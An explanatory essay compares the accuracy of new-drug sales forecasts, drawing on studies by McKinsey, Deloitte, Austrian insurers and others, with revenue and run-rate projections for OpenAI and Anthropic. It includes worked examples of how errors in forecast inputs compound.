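# What errors in new-drug sales forecasts can teach about AI revenue and compute projections

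## How drug sales forecasts and AI revenue forecasts are made

A drug sales forecast is an estimate of how much revenue a medicine will earn in each year after it goes on sale. The sponsor, the company that develops the drug and seeks its approval, needs the estimate long before then because it must pay for trials, factories and sales staff in advance. Most forecasts center on peak sales, the drug's highest annual revenue. Once actual sales are known, dividing the forecast by them gives the forecast-to-actual ratio, which is above 1 if the forecast was too high and below 1 if it was too low. Several studies have found more drugs with ratios above 1 than below.

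Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models, make similar projections. They and their investors estimate revenue several years ahead, and these estimates help determine how much the companies spend on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power used to train and run the models. Much of that spending is in compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease compute in future years. A company often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, so a forecast that is too high can cost it a great deal, as it can a drug company that has built a factory. So far, some AI forecasts have been too high and others too low.

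### From patients to dollars

Forecasters of new drugs usually start with sick people and work down to money. Gary Johnson, who trains pharmaceutical forecasters, describes a drug's sales in a country as the result of a cascade: some of the population have the disease, doctors diagnose some of those, prescribe for some of the diagnosed, choose the right class of drug for some, and choose the particular brand for fewer still. Written out with the money included, the patient-based formula is:

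*peak sales = people with the disease × share diagnosed × share treated × share eligible × the drug's share × price after discounts × share of doses taken*

The number of people with the disease is often the best-documented input. For its Patient Link data product, the health-data company IQVIA takes national populations from the United Nations and disease rates from medical journals and public health bodies.

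The share diagnosed is much less certain, because nobody has a list of the people doctors have missed. Screening studies sometimes give a solid number, but more often the forecaster makes an educated guess. *Developing a deeper understanding of diagnosis rates* (atelfo, 2021), a blog post by someone with experience of these models, reports that good figures are rarely available and that forecasters tend to enter a token value between 80% and 95%.

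Drug sales forecasts exclude diagnosed patients who get no medicine and those who could not take the new drug, perhaps because they have the wrong subtype of the disease or take something else that rules it out. Wolter, a forecaster quoted in *Drilling Down on Patient Data Is Crucial for Accurate Forecasting*, by the coverage-data firm MMIT, also excludes patients without insurance. A simple model treats the remaining pool as fixed, which Wolter finds acceptable for a single dose or a short course of treatment. For a drug that people take for years, a patient-flow model tracks patients entering and leaving the pool.

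The number of patients left after these cuts, multiplied by what each would spend, gives the market ceiling, which is the most the product could sell if everyone who might buy it did. The drug will win only part of that, and forecasters estimate how much from the sales histories of comparable earlier products, which the industry calls "analogs". *Forecasting new product market potential in the pharmaceutical industry*, an article in the marketing-research magazine Quirk's, describes this as a method in its own right. The forecaster studies existing competitors' prescription volumes, shares, labels, promotion and prices, and may then combine the result with a count of patients.

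Forecasters have to distinguish a drug's list price, which the sponsor publishes, from the price after discounts. A payer, the insurer or public health system that decides whether to pay for a drug and at what price, usually gets a discount, and the sponsor's revenue is what remains. Because the two sides seldom disclose the discount, analysts have to estimate prices after discounts even for years long past. IQVIA Institute's *Measuring the Estimated Size of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Market* (2026), for example, gives updated estimates of American drug spending going back to 2015.

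The last factor is the number of doses each patient takes. A patient who takes three tablets in every four prescribed buys three quarters as much of the drug, and some forecasts ignore this. In a worked example for beginners, Analytics Vidhya's *Forecasting in Pharmaceutical Industry (Patient-Level)* (2021) multiplies patients by market share, 180 vials a year and the list price. The formula omits discounts and missed doses, so the sponsor would collect less than the forecast total.

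### A worked example, and what small errors do to it

The table uses an invented drug for a chronic disease that affects 2 million people. Its list price is $12,500 a year, or $10,000 after payers' 20% discount. The middle columns show the formula's results with correct inputs. In the right columns, the head count is still correct, but each of the other six inputs is 10% too high.

| Step | Correct input | Running result | Input 10% too high | Running result |
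|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 (unchanged) | 2,000,000 |
| Share diagnosed | 75% | 1,500,000 | 82.5% | 1,650,000 |
| Share treated | 80% | 1,200,000 | 88% | 1,452,000 |
| Share eligible | 50% | 600,000 | 55% | 798,600 |
| The drug's share | 20% | 120,000 | 22% | 175,692 |
| Price after discounts | $10,000 | $1.2 billion | $11,000 | $1.93 billion |
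| Share of doses taken | 75% | $900 million | 82.5% | $1.59 billion |

The second forecast is 77% too high, because six factors of 1.1 multiply to 1.77. None of the altered inputs would surprise anyone in a meeting. For example, a diagnosis rate of 82.5% is near the bottom of the range that atelfo describes as the token guess.

Errors of this size can offset each other. With three inputs 10% too high and three 10% too low, the forecast is 3% too low. If each input is off by about 10% in a random direction, independently of the others, the forecast is typically off by about 25%. To reach 77%, all six errors have to be in the same direction, which is likely only when something affects all the inputs at once. The forecasting consultant David James describes one possible cause in pharmaphorum's *What makes a good (and bad) pharmaceutical forecast model*, where he says that when a model hides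 its assumptions, people with an interest in the answer will often supply them. A large error can also come from a single input. If the invented drug wins 10% of eligible patients where the forecaster expected 20%, the forecast is double the true figure even if every other input is right.

Practitioners disagree about how much detail helps. James wants models as simple as the decision allows, and warns against layering "guess upon guess". Johnson goes further and thinks that forecasting from disease figures, though sometimes useful, often creates unnecessary work and lowers accuracy. One reason it might lower accuracy is that each estimate multiplied into the forecast can be wrong. But a forecaster who skips these steps is still uncertain about how many patients have a diagnosis, and that uncertainty becomes part of a larger guess about the market.

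### From peak sales to a yearly forecast

Budgeting requires a sales figure for every year, so the forecaster estimates sales in the years before the peak with an uptake curve, the path of sales from launch to peak. (Launch means the date a drug first goes on sale, and also the first years of selling it.) People usually draw the curve as an S, slow at first, then steep, then flat. The Analytics Vidhya example uses a shorter path, in which the drug reaches 50% of its peak share in the first year, 85% in the second and all of it in the third, so the invented drug sells $450 million, then $765 million, then $900 million. A forecast can get the peak right and still be badly wrong in the early years if sales take six years to reach it and the forecaster assumed three.

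While the drug is still in trials, the forecaster also multiplies its projected sales by the probability of approval. That probability normally comes from a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes help judge a new forecast. Here, the reference class is earlier drugs at the same stage of testing. If 60% of those drugs won approval, the invented drug's forecast peak sales become $540 million.

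The $540 million figure is an average weighted by the chance of approval, since the drug will sell either about $900 million or nothing. The average is useful to a company that owns many drugs, but it can mislead anyone who later checks forecasts against sales. Suppose the drug wins approval and sells exactly $900 million a year at its peak. The ratio of the adjusted forecast to actual sales is 0.6, which makes the forecaster look pessimistic even though every input was perfect. A fair check on drugs that reached the market has to use the forecast before this adjustment.

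### The AI counterpart

AI companies sell in several ways at once. Developers and businesses mostly pay by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a word or a piece of one. Individuals pay a monthly subscription, or pay nothing and see advertisements. This gives an identity that matches the drug formula fairly closely:

*AI revenue = (users or business customers × share who pay × tokens each one uses × price per token) + subscriptions + advertising*

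A hypothetical AI company has 400,000 business accounts, of which 75% pay. Each paying account uses 10 billion tokens a year at $3 per million tokens, which comes to $30,000 per account and $9 billion in all. The company also has 500 million individual users. Of these, 4% subscribe at $20 a month, which brings in $4.8 billion a year. The other 480 million see advertisements worth $2.50 per user per year, which adds $1.2 billion. The forecast total is $15 billion a year.

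Errors multiply here too. If each of the four inputs to the token business is 10% too high, that $9 billion becomes $13.2 billion, an overstatement of 46%. But the three revenue lines are added together, so an error in one does not affect the others. This gives a company with several lines some protection that a single drug lacks, unless one cause, such as a weak new model, affects them all at once.

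The two formulas differ in how much each customer can use. A drug's label sets the dose, and patients don't take more of a drug because it has improved. A business's token use has no such limit. It can grow many times over when the business moves from asking a chatbot questions to running AI agents on long tasks, even if the AI company gains no customers. This makes the maximum size of the AI market hard to estimate. Drug forecasters can start from the number of people who have the disease, but there is no equivalent number for AI.

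### Run rate

AI companies most often describe their size by a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the period may be a quarter, a month or a single day. OpenAI declined to say how it calculates its run rate.

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, as *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains. (Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days.) Willison (2026) passed on a description of the method by Reuters Breakingviews in May 2026, and the company's November filing for its stock-market listing uses the same formula. The run rate for October 31 was about $81 billion. Revenue in the quarter that ended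 a month earlier was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion over four such quarters. Both numbers are correct, but they differ because they cover different periods and Anthropic was growing quickly between them.

A growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue over the past year, and using it to forecast the next year's revenue means assuming no further growth. Suppose a company earns $100 million in January and grows 10% every month. It earns $285 million in December, which multiplied by 12 gives a run rate of $3.4 billion, but its revenue for the year is $2.1 billion. The next year's revenue will equal the run rate if growth stops, but will reach $6.7 billion if the company keeps growing 10% a month.

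Real companies show a gap between annual revenue and run rate much like the one in the invented example. 董 (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.6 billion, while the company was announcing a run rate above $9 billion. OpenAI expected about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, half the run rate it hoped to reach by year-end.

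A run rate also reflects anything unusual about the short period it is based on. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the ChatGPT advertising business at $3 billion a year in early December, up from $2 billion before the holidays. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), the higher figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online advertising. Anthropic warns in its filing that holidays can also affect its run rate, and that the figure may include fees from customers it later finds to have broken its usage rules.

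OpenAI and Anthropic both sell partly through cloud providers, which keep a cut, but the two companies count this revenue differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by one that imitated Anthropic's. Comparing a forecast made by the second method with a result reported by the first would therefore give a forecast-to-actual ratio of about 1.4 even if the forecast was accurate. The same problem arises with drugs when one figure uses list prices and the other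 uses discounted prices.

### Forecasting before and after the first sale

A new drug has no sales to extrapolate, so forecasters start from patients. IQVIA's *Bridging the divide between demand and patient based forecasting* (2022) associates the patient-based method mainly with products new to the market. Once a drug has sales, forecasters can project the trend. *Best Practice Considerations for Creating a Pharmaceutical Forecast*, from the drug-data firm Evaluate, recommends this for short-term planning in stable markets. It also recommends projecting units or prescriptions rather than revenue, because price changes distort revenue.

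Frontier AI companies already have large revenues, so forecasters don't need to guess whether customers exist. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. Outside forecasters mostly extend the trend over several years, in revenue rather than tokens, in an unstable market. A drug forecaster following Evaluate's advice would avoid all of these practices.

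AI revenue forecasts depend heavily on which growth trend is carried forward. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment adviser's analysis of Anthropic's listing documents, projects about $82 billion of revenue for the next year if the third quarter's slowdown continues. The slowest of eight growth rates that the firm measured in the filing gives about $193 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), by two staff members of the research group Epoch AI, extends the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If that revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. The article does not treat this as a reasonable forecast, but uses it to show that growth must slow or AI must remake the economy.

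Another method is to start from what large technology companies are spending on AI and calculate the sales that would justify it. Using this method, the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings report in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026) that several independent estimates fall between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion of additional revenue a year by 2030, five or six times the current level. Such figures don't show whether customers will spend that much, though people sometimes quote them as forecasts.

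The drug forecasts that most resemble AI projections are probably the ones analysts make a year or two after launch, when they have some sales data but don't yet know what peak sales will be. AI companies' newer lines of business, such as advertising in ChatGPT, are closer to a drug before launch.

### Who makes the forecasts

The sponsor's own team makes the first sales forecast for a drug, and the company uses these forecasts to choose which drugs to develop. When it picks the projects with the highest estimates, it picks some whose estimates are high by mistake, so the chosen drugs tend to sell less than forecast, an error known as the selection effect. Sponsors also hire consultants such as IQVIA, which offers a model of the American market in *Patient level forecasting and asset evaluation* (2020). The model adds the behavior of prescribers, patients and payers to the count of patients.

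Stock analysts at banks and brokerages make forecasts for investors, and the average of their published forecasts for a product or company is called the consensus forecast. Researchers rely heavily on it because it is public and dated, while sponsors rarely release their internal forecasts. Payers also make forecasts, to estimate how a new drug will affect their budgets.

AI companies' own numbers mostly become public through presentations to investors, or through leaks from them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* (2026) cautions that figures companies share with investors shortly before a share sale are part of a pitch. Banks that arrange such sales also make projections. Economists, investment advisers and research groups such as Epoch AI work from public information, which was very limited for a long time. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*,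 a discussion among stock analysts before Anthropic published its accounts, one complaint was that the revenue numbers were "all over the place".

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its filing includes no forecast, only a warning that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, so forecasting is left to outsiders. Stock analysts now have proper accounts to work from and can build a consensus forecast much as they do for a drug maker. OpenAI remains private and plans to list in 2027. Until then, the public has only leaked targets and a run rate calculated by an unknown method. Drug payers have no obvious counterpart in AI. Plenty of businesses must be budgeting for tokens, but no large buyer publishes an estimate of total spending across all buyers.

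## How far drug sales forecasts miss, and in which direction

Most forecasts of a new drug's sales are far off. Researchers who have compared forecasts with actual sales agree on that, for both sponsors and stock analysts, in the United States and in Europe, but they agree much less about whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The forecasts sponsors gave payers were mostly too high in Austria and Wales, but mostly too low in Bulgaria some years later. Stock analysts' forecasts of peak sales were too high about as often as too low.

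### Bias and spread

Bias is error in one direction, and spread is how much the errors differ from one drug to the next. Suppose five drugs each sell $100 million. A forecaster who predicted $130 million for all five has a bias but no spread, and anyone who knows the bias can remove it by dividing by 1.3. A second forecaster predicted $40 million, $80 million, $100 million, $125 million and $250 million. These forecasts have no consistent bias, because they are too high and too low by the same factors, but no single correction would make them useful.

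The rival's forecast-to-actual ratios are 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1.25 and 2.5. The median, or middle value, is exactly 1. The mean is 1.19, which looks like a 19% bias. Ratios can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few extreme overestimates pull the mean up even when the typical forecast is about right. The gap can be large in real data. *A novel method for predicting the budget impact of innovative medicines*, a test of a model of Dutch spending on cancer drugs, reports a mean error of a factor of 2.94 and a median of 1.57. (That measure treats double and half as errors of the same size, so it shows spread and nothing about direction.)

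### Analysts' forecasts of peak sales

In 2013, Myoung Cha, Bassel Rifai and Pasha Sarraf of the consulting firm McKinsey published a study of more than 1,700 analysts' forecasts for 260 drugs launched between 2002 and 2011. They compared the consensus forecasts with the drugs' actual peak sales and found that more than 60% were too high or too low by over 40%. The errors shrank slowly. According to Fierce Pharma, the average error was 71% a year before launch, 58% at launch and still 45% six years after launch.

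Yet the median forecast was within 4% of actual peak sales. Errors like these may partly cancel for an investor who holds a hundred drugs, but not for a company with only one. The small median error also hides differences in direction between groups of drugs. Analysts tended to forecast too low for cancer drugs and too high for drugs that treat the heart or the central nervous system. Before launch, they were more likely to underestimate sales of large companies' products and overestimate those of small companies.

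Press accounts of the study often repeat the figure 160% but disagree about what it means. Business Insider India's *Biotech Forecasters Are Usually Way Too Optimistic About Drug Sales* (2014) relayed a Morgan Stanley research note that put forecasts "in general" above 160% of peak sales, which would make the typical ratio of forecast to actual sales more than 1.6. But the article also quotes Cha and colleagues directly, who counted 53 consensus forecasts that were too high "by more than 160% of the actual peak revenues". Taken literally, this means those forecasts were more than 2.6 times the actual figure.

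Fifty-three is 20% of the 260 drugs or 3% of the 1,700 forecasts, depending on which total the count comes from. Either way, the ratio of 1.6 describes the worst overestimates. It can't be typical, because the median forecast is within 4% of actual sales.

### Analysts' forecasts of the first years on sale

Checking a forecast of peak sales can take a decade, so most other studies check forecasts for a drug's first year on the market, or its first three. Nearly all of these studies come from consulting firms that advise drug companies on launches, and a high failure rate helps those firms sell their advice. Most of the firms took their consensus forecasts from the data firm Evaluate, but the share of launches they found falling short still ranges from about a third to two-thirds.

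The highest rate comes from *The secret of successful drug launches* (Ahlawat, Chierchia and van Arkel, 2014), another McKinsey study. It compared first-year sales of 210 drugs launched between 2003 and 2009 with consensus forecasts from a year before launch. Sales were 40% of forecast or less for 44% of the drugs, and between 41% and 80% for another 22%, so two-thirds of the drugs fell at least a fifth short.

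Deloitte's *Key factors to improve drug launches* (2020) reports very different results, using the same source of forecasts and nearly the same cut-offs. Of 149 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2012 and 2017, 36% sold less than 80% of their first-year forecast, 16% came within 20% of it, and 48% sold more than 120% of it. For 26% of the drugs, sales were more than double the forecast.

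The gap is partly due to when the forecasts were made. Deloitte used forecasts available at approval, when analysts knew the drug's label and often its price. Ahlawat and colleagues note that forecasts improve as launch approaches.

Deloitte also left out every drug that sold less than $50 million over its first three years. This would exclude a drug that analysts expected to sell $500 million but that sold $30 million, even though it would be one of the worst misses of the period. The FDA approved about 38 new drugs a year, or roughly 230 over the six years, so about 80 are missing from Deloitte's sample of 149, because of this cutoff or for other reasons such as a lack of data. If all the missing drugs had sold below forecast, the share falling short would rise from 36% to about 58%. The exclusion could therefore explain much, but not all, of the difference from the McKinsey result.

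Other counts fall between these two. L.E.K. Consulting's *Biopharma Launch Trends* compares the consensus forecast at launch, or as near to it as possible, with total American sales over the first three years, for drugs launched between 2004 and 2016. About 40% of the drugs fell more than 20% short of the consensus. (A summary box gives about half, but the text and the chart both give 40%.) Bain's *How To Make Your Drug Launch A Success*, published in In Vivo, reports that nearly 50% of launches over eight years fell below analysts' expectations, and more than 25% did not reach half the forecast.

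Giovanniello (2018), in *Drug Launch Performance*, found that slightly more drugs sold above forecast than below it. The consulting firm Health Advances, where Giovanniello worked, compared the sales of 74 drugs launched between 2010 and 2014 with the last forecasts made before launch. In the first year, 38% sold more than forecast and 32% sold less, counting only misses of at least 10% and at least $10 million. The dollar minimum keeps many small drugs out of both groups. For example, a drug forecast to sell $8 million that sold $1 million doesn't count as a miss.

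The exact percentage cut-off has a limited effect because few drugs sell close to forecast. Only 16% of Deloitte's drugs were within 20% of forecast, so a narrower band could move only some of that 16% into the other groups. The share was even smaller among companies launching their first product. *US emerging pharma and biotech first launches*, by the consulting firm ZS, covers 30 such launches from 2019 to 2021, of which 13 were more than 20% below forecast, 13 were more than 20% above, and four were in between. This is close to spread without bias, although the sample is small and most of the launches took place during the pandemic.

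A drug that sells below forecast in its first year usually stays below forecast. In the McKinsey sample, 78% of the drugs that fell short in the first year fell short again in the second, and 70% of those fell short in the third, so a little over a third of all the drugs were below forecast in all three years. Deloitte found that about 70% of first-year misses were still misses in each of the next two years. Giovanniello found a lower figure, 58%.

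### Launches since 2018

Newer studies disagree about how often launches miss their forecasts. Deloitte later extended its sample to 284 drugs that launched between 2012 and 2021, and PharmaNewsIntelligence's *How Can Pharmaceutical Companies Meet Drug Launch Expectations* reports that 98 of them (35%) missed. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) counted 227 launches from 2020 to 2024 and found that more than half missed, including 47% of large companies' launches and 63% of emerging companies' launches.

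Trinity Life Sciences' *Fourth Annual Next-Gen Launch Report* presents 2024 as a record year because 50% of new launches outsold their first-year forecasts. If that figure includes launches that beat their forecasts by any amount, launches would also beat unbiased forecasts half the time.

The most informative recent study follows each drug for longer than the others do. In *What 69 U.S. products reveal about first-launch performance over time*, Jain and Sinha examined first launches by companies between 2018 and 2024. In the launch year, 27 of the 69 drugs sold more than 20% below forecast, 12 were within 20% of it, and 30 sold more than 20% above it. Measured against the same original forecasts, the share selling more than 20% below rose from 40% in the launch year to 65% two years later. Overall, analysts forecast roughly the right level of sales for the launch year but expected too much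 growth afterward.

By then, most of the analysts had changed their numbers. They cut the next year's forecast by about 40% for 40 of the drugs and raised it by about 104% for 22 others. Of the 27 drugs that fell short in the launch year, 23 were still below the original forecast two years later, but only 10 were below the revised one. Comparing sales with each year's latest forecast therefore shows far fewer failures than comparing them with the original forecast, for the same drugs and sales. The original forecast is the relevant one for a company that has already built a factory.

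Deloitte's figures show less decline. Based on its rates for drugs that hit or missed forecast in their first year, about 40% were below forecast in the third year, compared with 36% in the first. Here too, the $50 million minimum may have excluded some of the drugs that faded.

### What sponsors tell payers

Austria, like some other countries, requires companies to submit a sales forecast when they ask a public insurer to cover a drug, and its insurers also know how much of each drug they later paid for. *Assessing the Accuracy of Sales Forecasts Submitted by Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kossmeier, Themanns and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of packages forecast with the number reimbursed over the first three years, for 102 drugs whose companies applied between 2005 and 2014. Because the comparison is in packages, price cuts cannot explain the errors.

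Forecasts were too high for 60.8% of the drugs. The median ratio of forecast to actual sales was 1.33, but because the sample is small, the true median could plausibly be anywhere from 1.03 to 1.74. The forecast was more than double actual sales for 37.3% of the drugs and less than half for 18.6%. So about 56% of the forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and two-thirds of those were too high.

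The median ratio rose from 1.18 in the first year to 1.30 in the second and 1.34 in the third. The share of forecasts off by a factor of two rose from 50% in the first year to 56% in the third. Jain and Sinha found the same drift among American analysts, though the forecasters and the health system were different. Part of the drift may come from drugs that reach their expected sales later than planned.

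Kossmeier and colleagues found no improvement over the decade, with sponsors that applied in 2014 forecasting about as badly as those that applied in 2005. Forecast accuracy also did not depend on whether the insurers restricted a drug's use, which is surprising because sponsors submit forecasts before they know the restrictions and cannot revise them afterwards.

Most of the Austrian authors work for the federation of insurers that receives these forecasts and negotiates prices with the sponsors, so they had some incentive to find the forecasts unreliable. But the data are administrative records, and the method leaves little room for judgment. The sample contains only drugs that the insurers agreed to cover and that stayed on the list for three full years, so the worst failures may be missing.

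*Estimated Versus Observed Expenditure Associated with Medicines* (Keeping, Deslandes and colleagues, 2019) found a stronger result in the same direction. It compared sponsors' estimates of spending with what the Welsh health service spent. According to Kossmeier and colleagues' summary, the study covered 49 drugs from 2005 to 2013, and 82% of the estimates were too high. Spending was on average 41% below the estimate in the first year and 62% below it in the third.

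In Bulgaria, by contrast, forecasts of patient numbers were too low. *Accuracy of Budget Impact Projections in Bulgarian Health Technology Assessment* (Kostadinov, Raycheva and colleagues, 2025) covers twelve drugs that passed the country's official assessment in 2019. It compares the number of patients forecast in each sponsor's submission with the number whose treatment the national insurer paid for. The forecasts were close in the first year, when the median drug had 1.1 times as many patients as forecast. By 2025 it had 1.6 times as many, a forecast-to-actual ratio of about 0.6. The paper attributes the excess mainly to drugs that later won approval for more diseases, and to fast adoption by doctors.

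The figures for single drugs deserve little weight. For example, the paper reports that the cancer drug avelumab had 21.3 times as many patients as forecast, but its patient counts, 2,040 against a forecast of 8, give a ratio of 255. Half of the twelve drugs were for cancer, where analysts' forecasts also tend to be too low. The Bulgarian result is therefore weak evidence about sponsors in general, but it shows that their forecasts to payers are not always too high.

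### What a drug will cost a health system

Payers and outside analysts also estimate how much a new drug will add to health spending. Before new hepatitis C drugs were introduced, the Dutch National Healthcare Institute expected them to cost between €388 million and €510 million. Kossmeier and colleagues report that they actually cost €248 million, so the forecast was 1.6 to 2.1 times the actual cost. In Brazil, an estimate for the arthritis drug adalimumab was 463% too high, partly because the number of patients was uncertain and partly because prices changed.

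In a broader 2017 study, Broder and colleagues found 25 published prelaunch estimates of what new drugs would cost in the United States. The estimates came from consulting firms, analyst firms and a nonprofit that assesses drug prices. The mean ratio of forecast to actual cost was 5.5, and the ratios ranged from 0.2 for the psoriasis drug secukinumab to 37.5 for a class of cholesterol drugs called PCSK9 inhibitors.

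That mean is probably the most alarming number in the literature and the least useful for judging a typical forecast. One estimate with a ratio of 37.5 adds 1.5 to a mean of 25 ratios. Without it the mean would be about 4.2, which is still high, so that estimate doesn't account for all of the overestimation. The paper also presented the result as $5.50 of predicted cost for every $1 of actual cost, which doesn't follow, because a mean of ratios gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one. Finding the predicted cost per actual dollar requires dividing total predicted cost by total actual cost.

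Amgen, a drug maker, paid for the study, and three of its four authors worked for a research company Amgen had hired. Payers often restrict access to a drug they expect to be expensive, so a drug maker benefits from evidence that such expectations are exaggerated. Amgen also sells one of the PCSK9 inhibitors. These interests don't make the ratios wrong, but the authors describe their sample as small and non-random, and with only 25 estimates, the choice of which to include matters a great deal.

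### Which drugs outsell their forecasts

The clearest pattern in analysts' forecasts is that new kinds of treatment meet or beat them more often than other drugs do. In Deloitte's data, 74% of drugs with priority review met or beat their first-year forecasts, compared with 47% of drugs with standard review. Priority review is a faster process that the FDA reserves for likely major advances against serious conditions. Drugs that specialists prescribe also did better than other drugs (72% against 48%), as did drugs officially designated as rare-disease treatments (73% against 57%). These categories overlap heavily, so they are not three separate findings.

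Sandadi, Bergen and Sharma (2022), in *What data can tell us about drug type and launch performance*, grouped launches from 2017 to 2021 by how novel the drugs were. The median drug for a previously untreated disease sold 147% of its launch-year forecast, and the median latecomer, a drug that follows others of its type into an established market, sold 82%. These are forecast-to-actual ratios of about 0.7 and 1.2. Latecomers were the largest group, at 38% of launches, so forecasts in a sample with more of them would look more optimistic even if analysts forecast each type of drug the same way. Across all four groups, about 45% of drugs missed their forecasts by more than 10%.

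The forecasts that sponsors submitted in Austria show the opposite pattern. Kossmeier and colleagues found a median ratio of 1.84 for the more innovative drugs and 1.04 for those similar to existing ones. (The paper's abstract reverses this result.) Broder and colleagues also found larger overestimates for drugs that were the first of their type. Perhaps analysts are cautious about a new kind of drug while sponsors and cost estimators assume that every eligible patient will soon get it, but no one has tested this by comparing their forecasts for the same drugs.

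Austrian sponsors' forecasts were typically much more accurate in markets where companies were developing many new drugs (median ratio 0.98) than in markets where they were developing fewer (2.15). Kossmeier and colleagues had expected the reverse, since new rivals should make sales harder to predict, and they offer no firm explanation. Even in the markets with many drugs in development, 53% of forecasts were off by a factor of two or more.

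Forecasts are most consistently too low for cancer drugs. Cha and colleagues found that analysts were more likely to underestimate their sales, and the Austrian median for cancer and immune-system drugs was 0.71. A likely reason is that cancer drugs often win approval for further uses after launch. The evidence on heart drugs is mixed. Analysts overestimated their sales, and L.E.K. found that about half fell more than 20% short of forecasts, but the Austrian sponsors' forecasts were typically too low, with a median of 0.74. The differences between diseases in the Austrian data could be due to chance, because some groups contain only nine or ten drugs.

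The studies conflict on company size. In Deloitte's sample, 53% of large companies' rare-disease drugs met or beat forecasts, against 92% of small companies' drugs. L.E.K. found that small companies did worse, with 50% to 62% of their drugs falling more than 20% short of forecasts, depending on the kind of market, against 33% to 41% for larger companies. Alvarez & Marsal's figures for emerging companies are consistent with this. Deloitte's minimum of $50 million may explain the conflict, because a failed drug from a small company is more likely to fall below it. Deloitte's sample also included only 22 drugs from small companies.

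### The studies side by side

The table gives the main result of each study that reports its sample. "Below" means that a drug's sales fell short of the forecast by more than the study's cut-off.

| Study | Whose forecast, and when | What it was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | Analysts, from a year before launch to years after | Peak sales of 260 drugs, launches 2002–2011 | Median within 4%; over 60% off by more than 40% |
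| Ahlawat and colleagues | Analysts, a year before launch | First-year sales of 210 drugs, 2003–2009 | 66% below |
| L.E.K. Consulting | Analysts, at or near launch | US sales over three years, 2004–2016 | About 40% below |
| Giovanniello | Analysts, just before launch | First-year sales of 74 drugs, 2010–2014 | 32% below, 38% above |
| Deloitte | Analysts, at approval | First-year US sales of 149 drugs, 2012–2017 | 36% below, 48% above |
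| Sandadi and colleagues | Analysts, for the launch year | Launch-year sales, 2017–2021 | Median sales 82% to 147% of forecast, by type of drug |
| ZS | Analysts, before launch | Launch-year US sales of 30 first products, 2019–2021 | 43% below, 43% above |
| Jain and Sinha | Analysts, for the launch year and two years after | US sales of 69 first products, 2018–2024 | 40% below, rising to 65% |
| Alvarez & Marsal | Forecaster and date not stated | 227 launches, 2020–2024 | 47% of large and 63% of emerging companies' launches below |
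| Kossmeier and colleagues | Sponsors, when applying for coverage | Packages over three years, 102 drugs, applications 2005–2014 | Median ratio 1.33; 61% too high |
| Keeping and colleagues | Sponsors, when applying for coverage | Welsh spending on 49 drugs, 2005–2013 | 82% too high |
| Kostadinov and colleagues | Sponsors, at assessment in 2019 | Patients on 12 drugs in 2025 | Median ratio about 0.6 |
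| Broder and colleagues | Consultants, analysts and a nonprofit, before launch | US sales, 25 estimates | Mean ratio 5.5 |

Sponsors look more optimistic than analysts in these studies, but the two groups were forecasting different things. Sponsors forecast packages, patients or spending in small European countries, where one insurer or health service decides what to cover. Analysts forecast revenue, mostly in the United States, and none of the studies compares a sponsor's forecast with an analyst's for the same drug. Kossmeier and colleagues note that large listed companies have to keep what they tell payers consistent with what they tell investors, so the two kinds of forecast may be less independent than they look.

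Every sample also leaves out the drugs that never reached the market. Suppose analysts forecast $500 million in peak sales for each of ten drugs, assuming regulators approve them. Six are approved and sell exactly $500 million each, and the other four sell nothing. A study of the approved drugs would find perfect forecasts, with a ratio of 1. Someone who invested in all ten, relying on those forecasts, would have expected total peak sales of $5 billion and seen $3 billion, a ratio of 1.67.

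The omission can also make analysts look too pessimistic if they had already multiplied sales by the chance of approval, as in the invented example earlier. The effect is probably small in studies that use forecasts from the last months before launch, when most of the risk has passed. It could be larger for forecasts made a year earlier, which Cha and colleagues found had the widest errors.

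## How AI companies' forecasts have compared with results

Studies of drug forecasts can cover hundreds of launches. In frontier AI, only OpenAI and Anthropic have large revenues, and there are only about two years of forecasts to check. Most forecasts made in 2025 for a year or more ahead were too low, some by a factor of three or more. Several of OpenAI's own targets were too high, but by much less.

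Annual revenue and run rate need separate treatment, since a ratio that mixes the two is meaningless.

### What the two companies have earned

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | about $13 billion | about $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | about $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
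| Run rate, end of 2024 | about $5.5 billion | about $0.9 billion |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | about $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| Latest run rate | about $50 billion (end of November 2026) | about $81 billion (October 31, 2026) |

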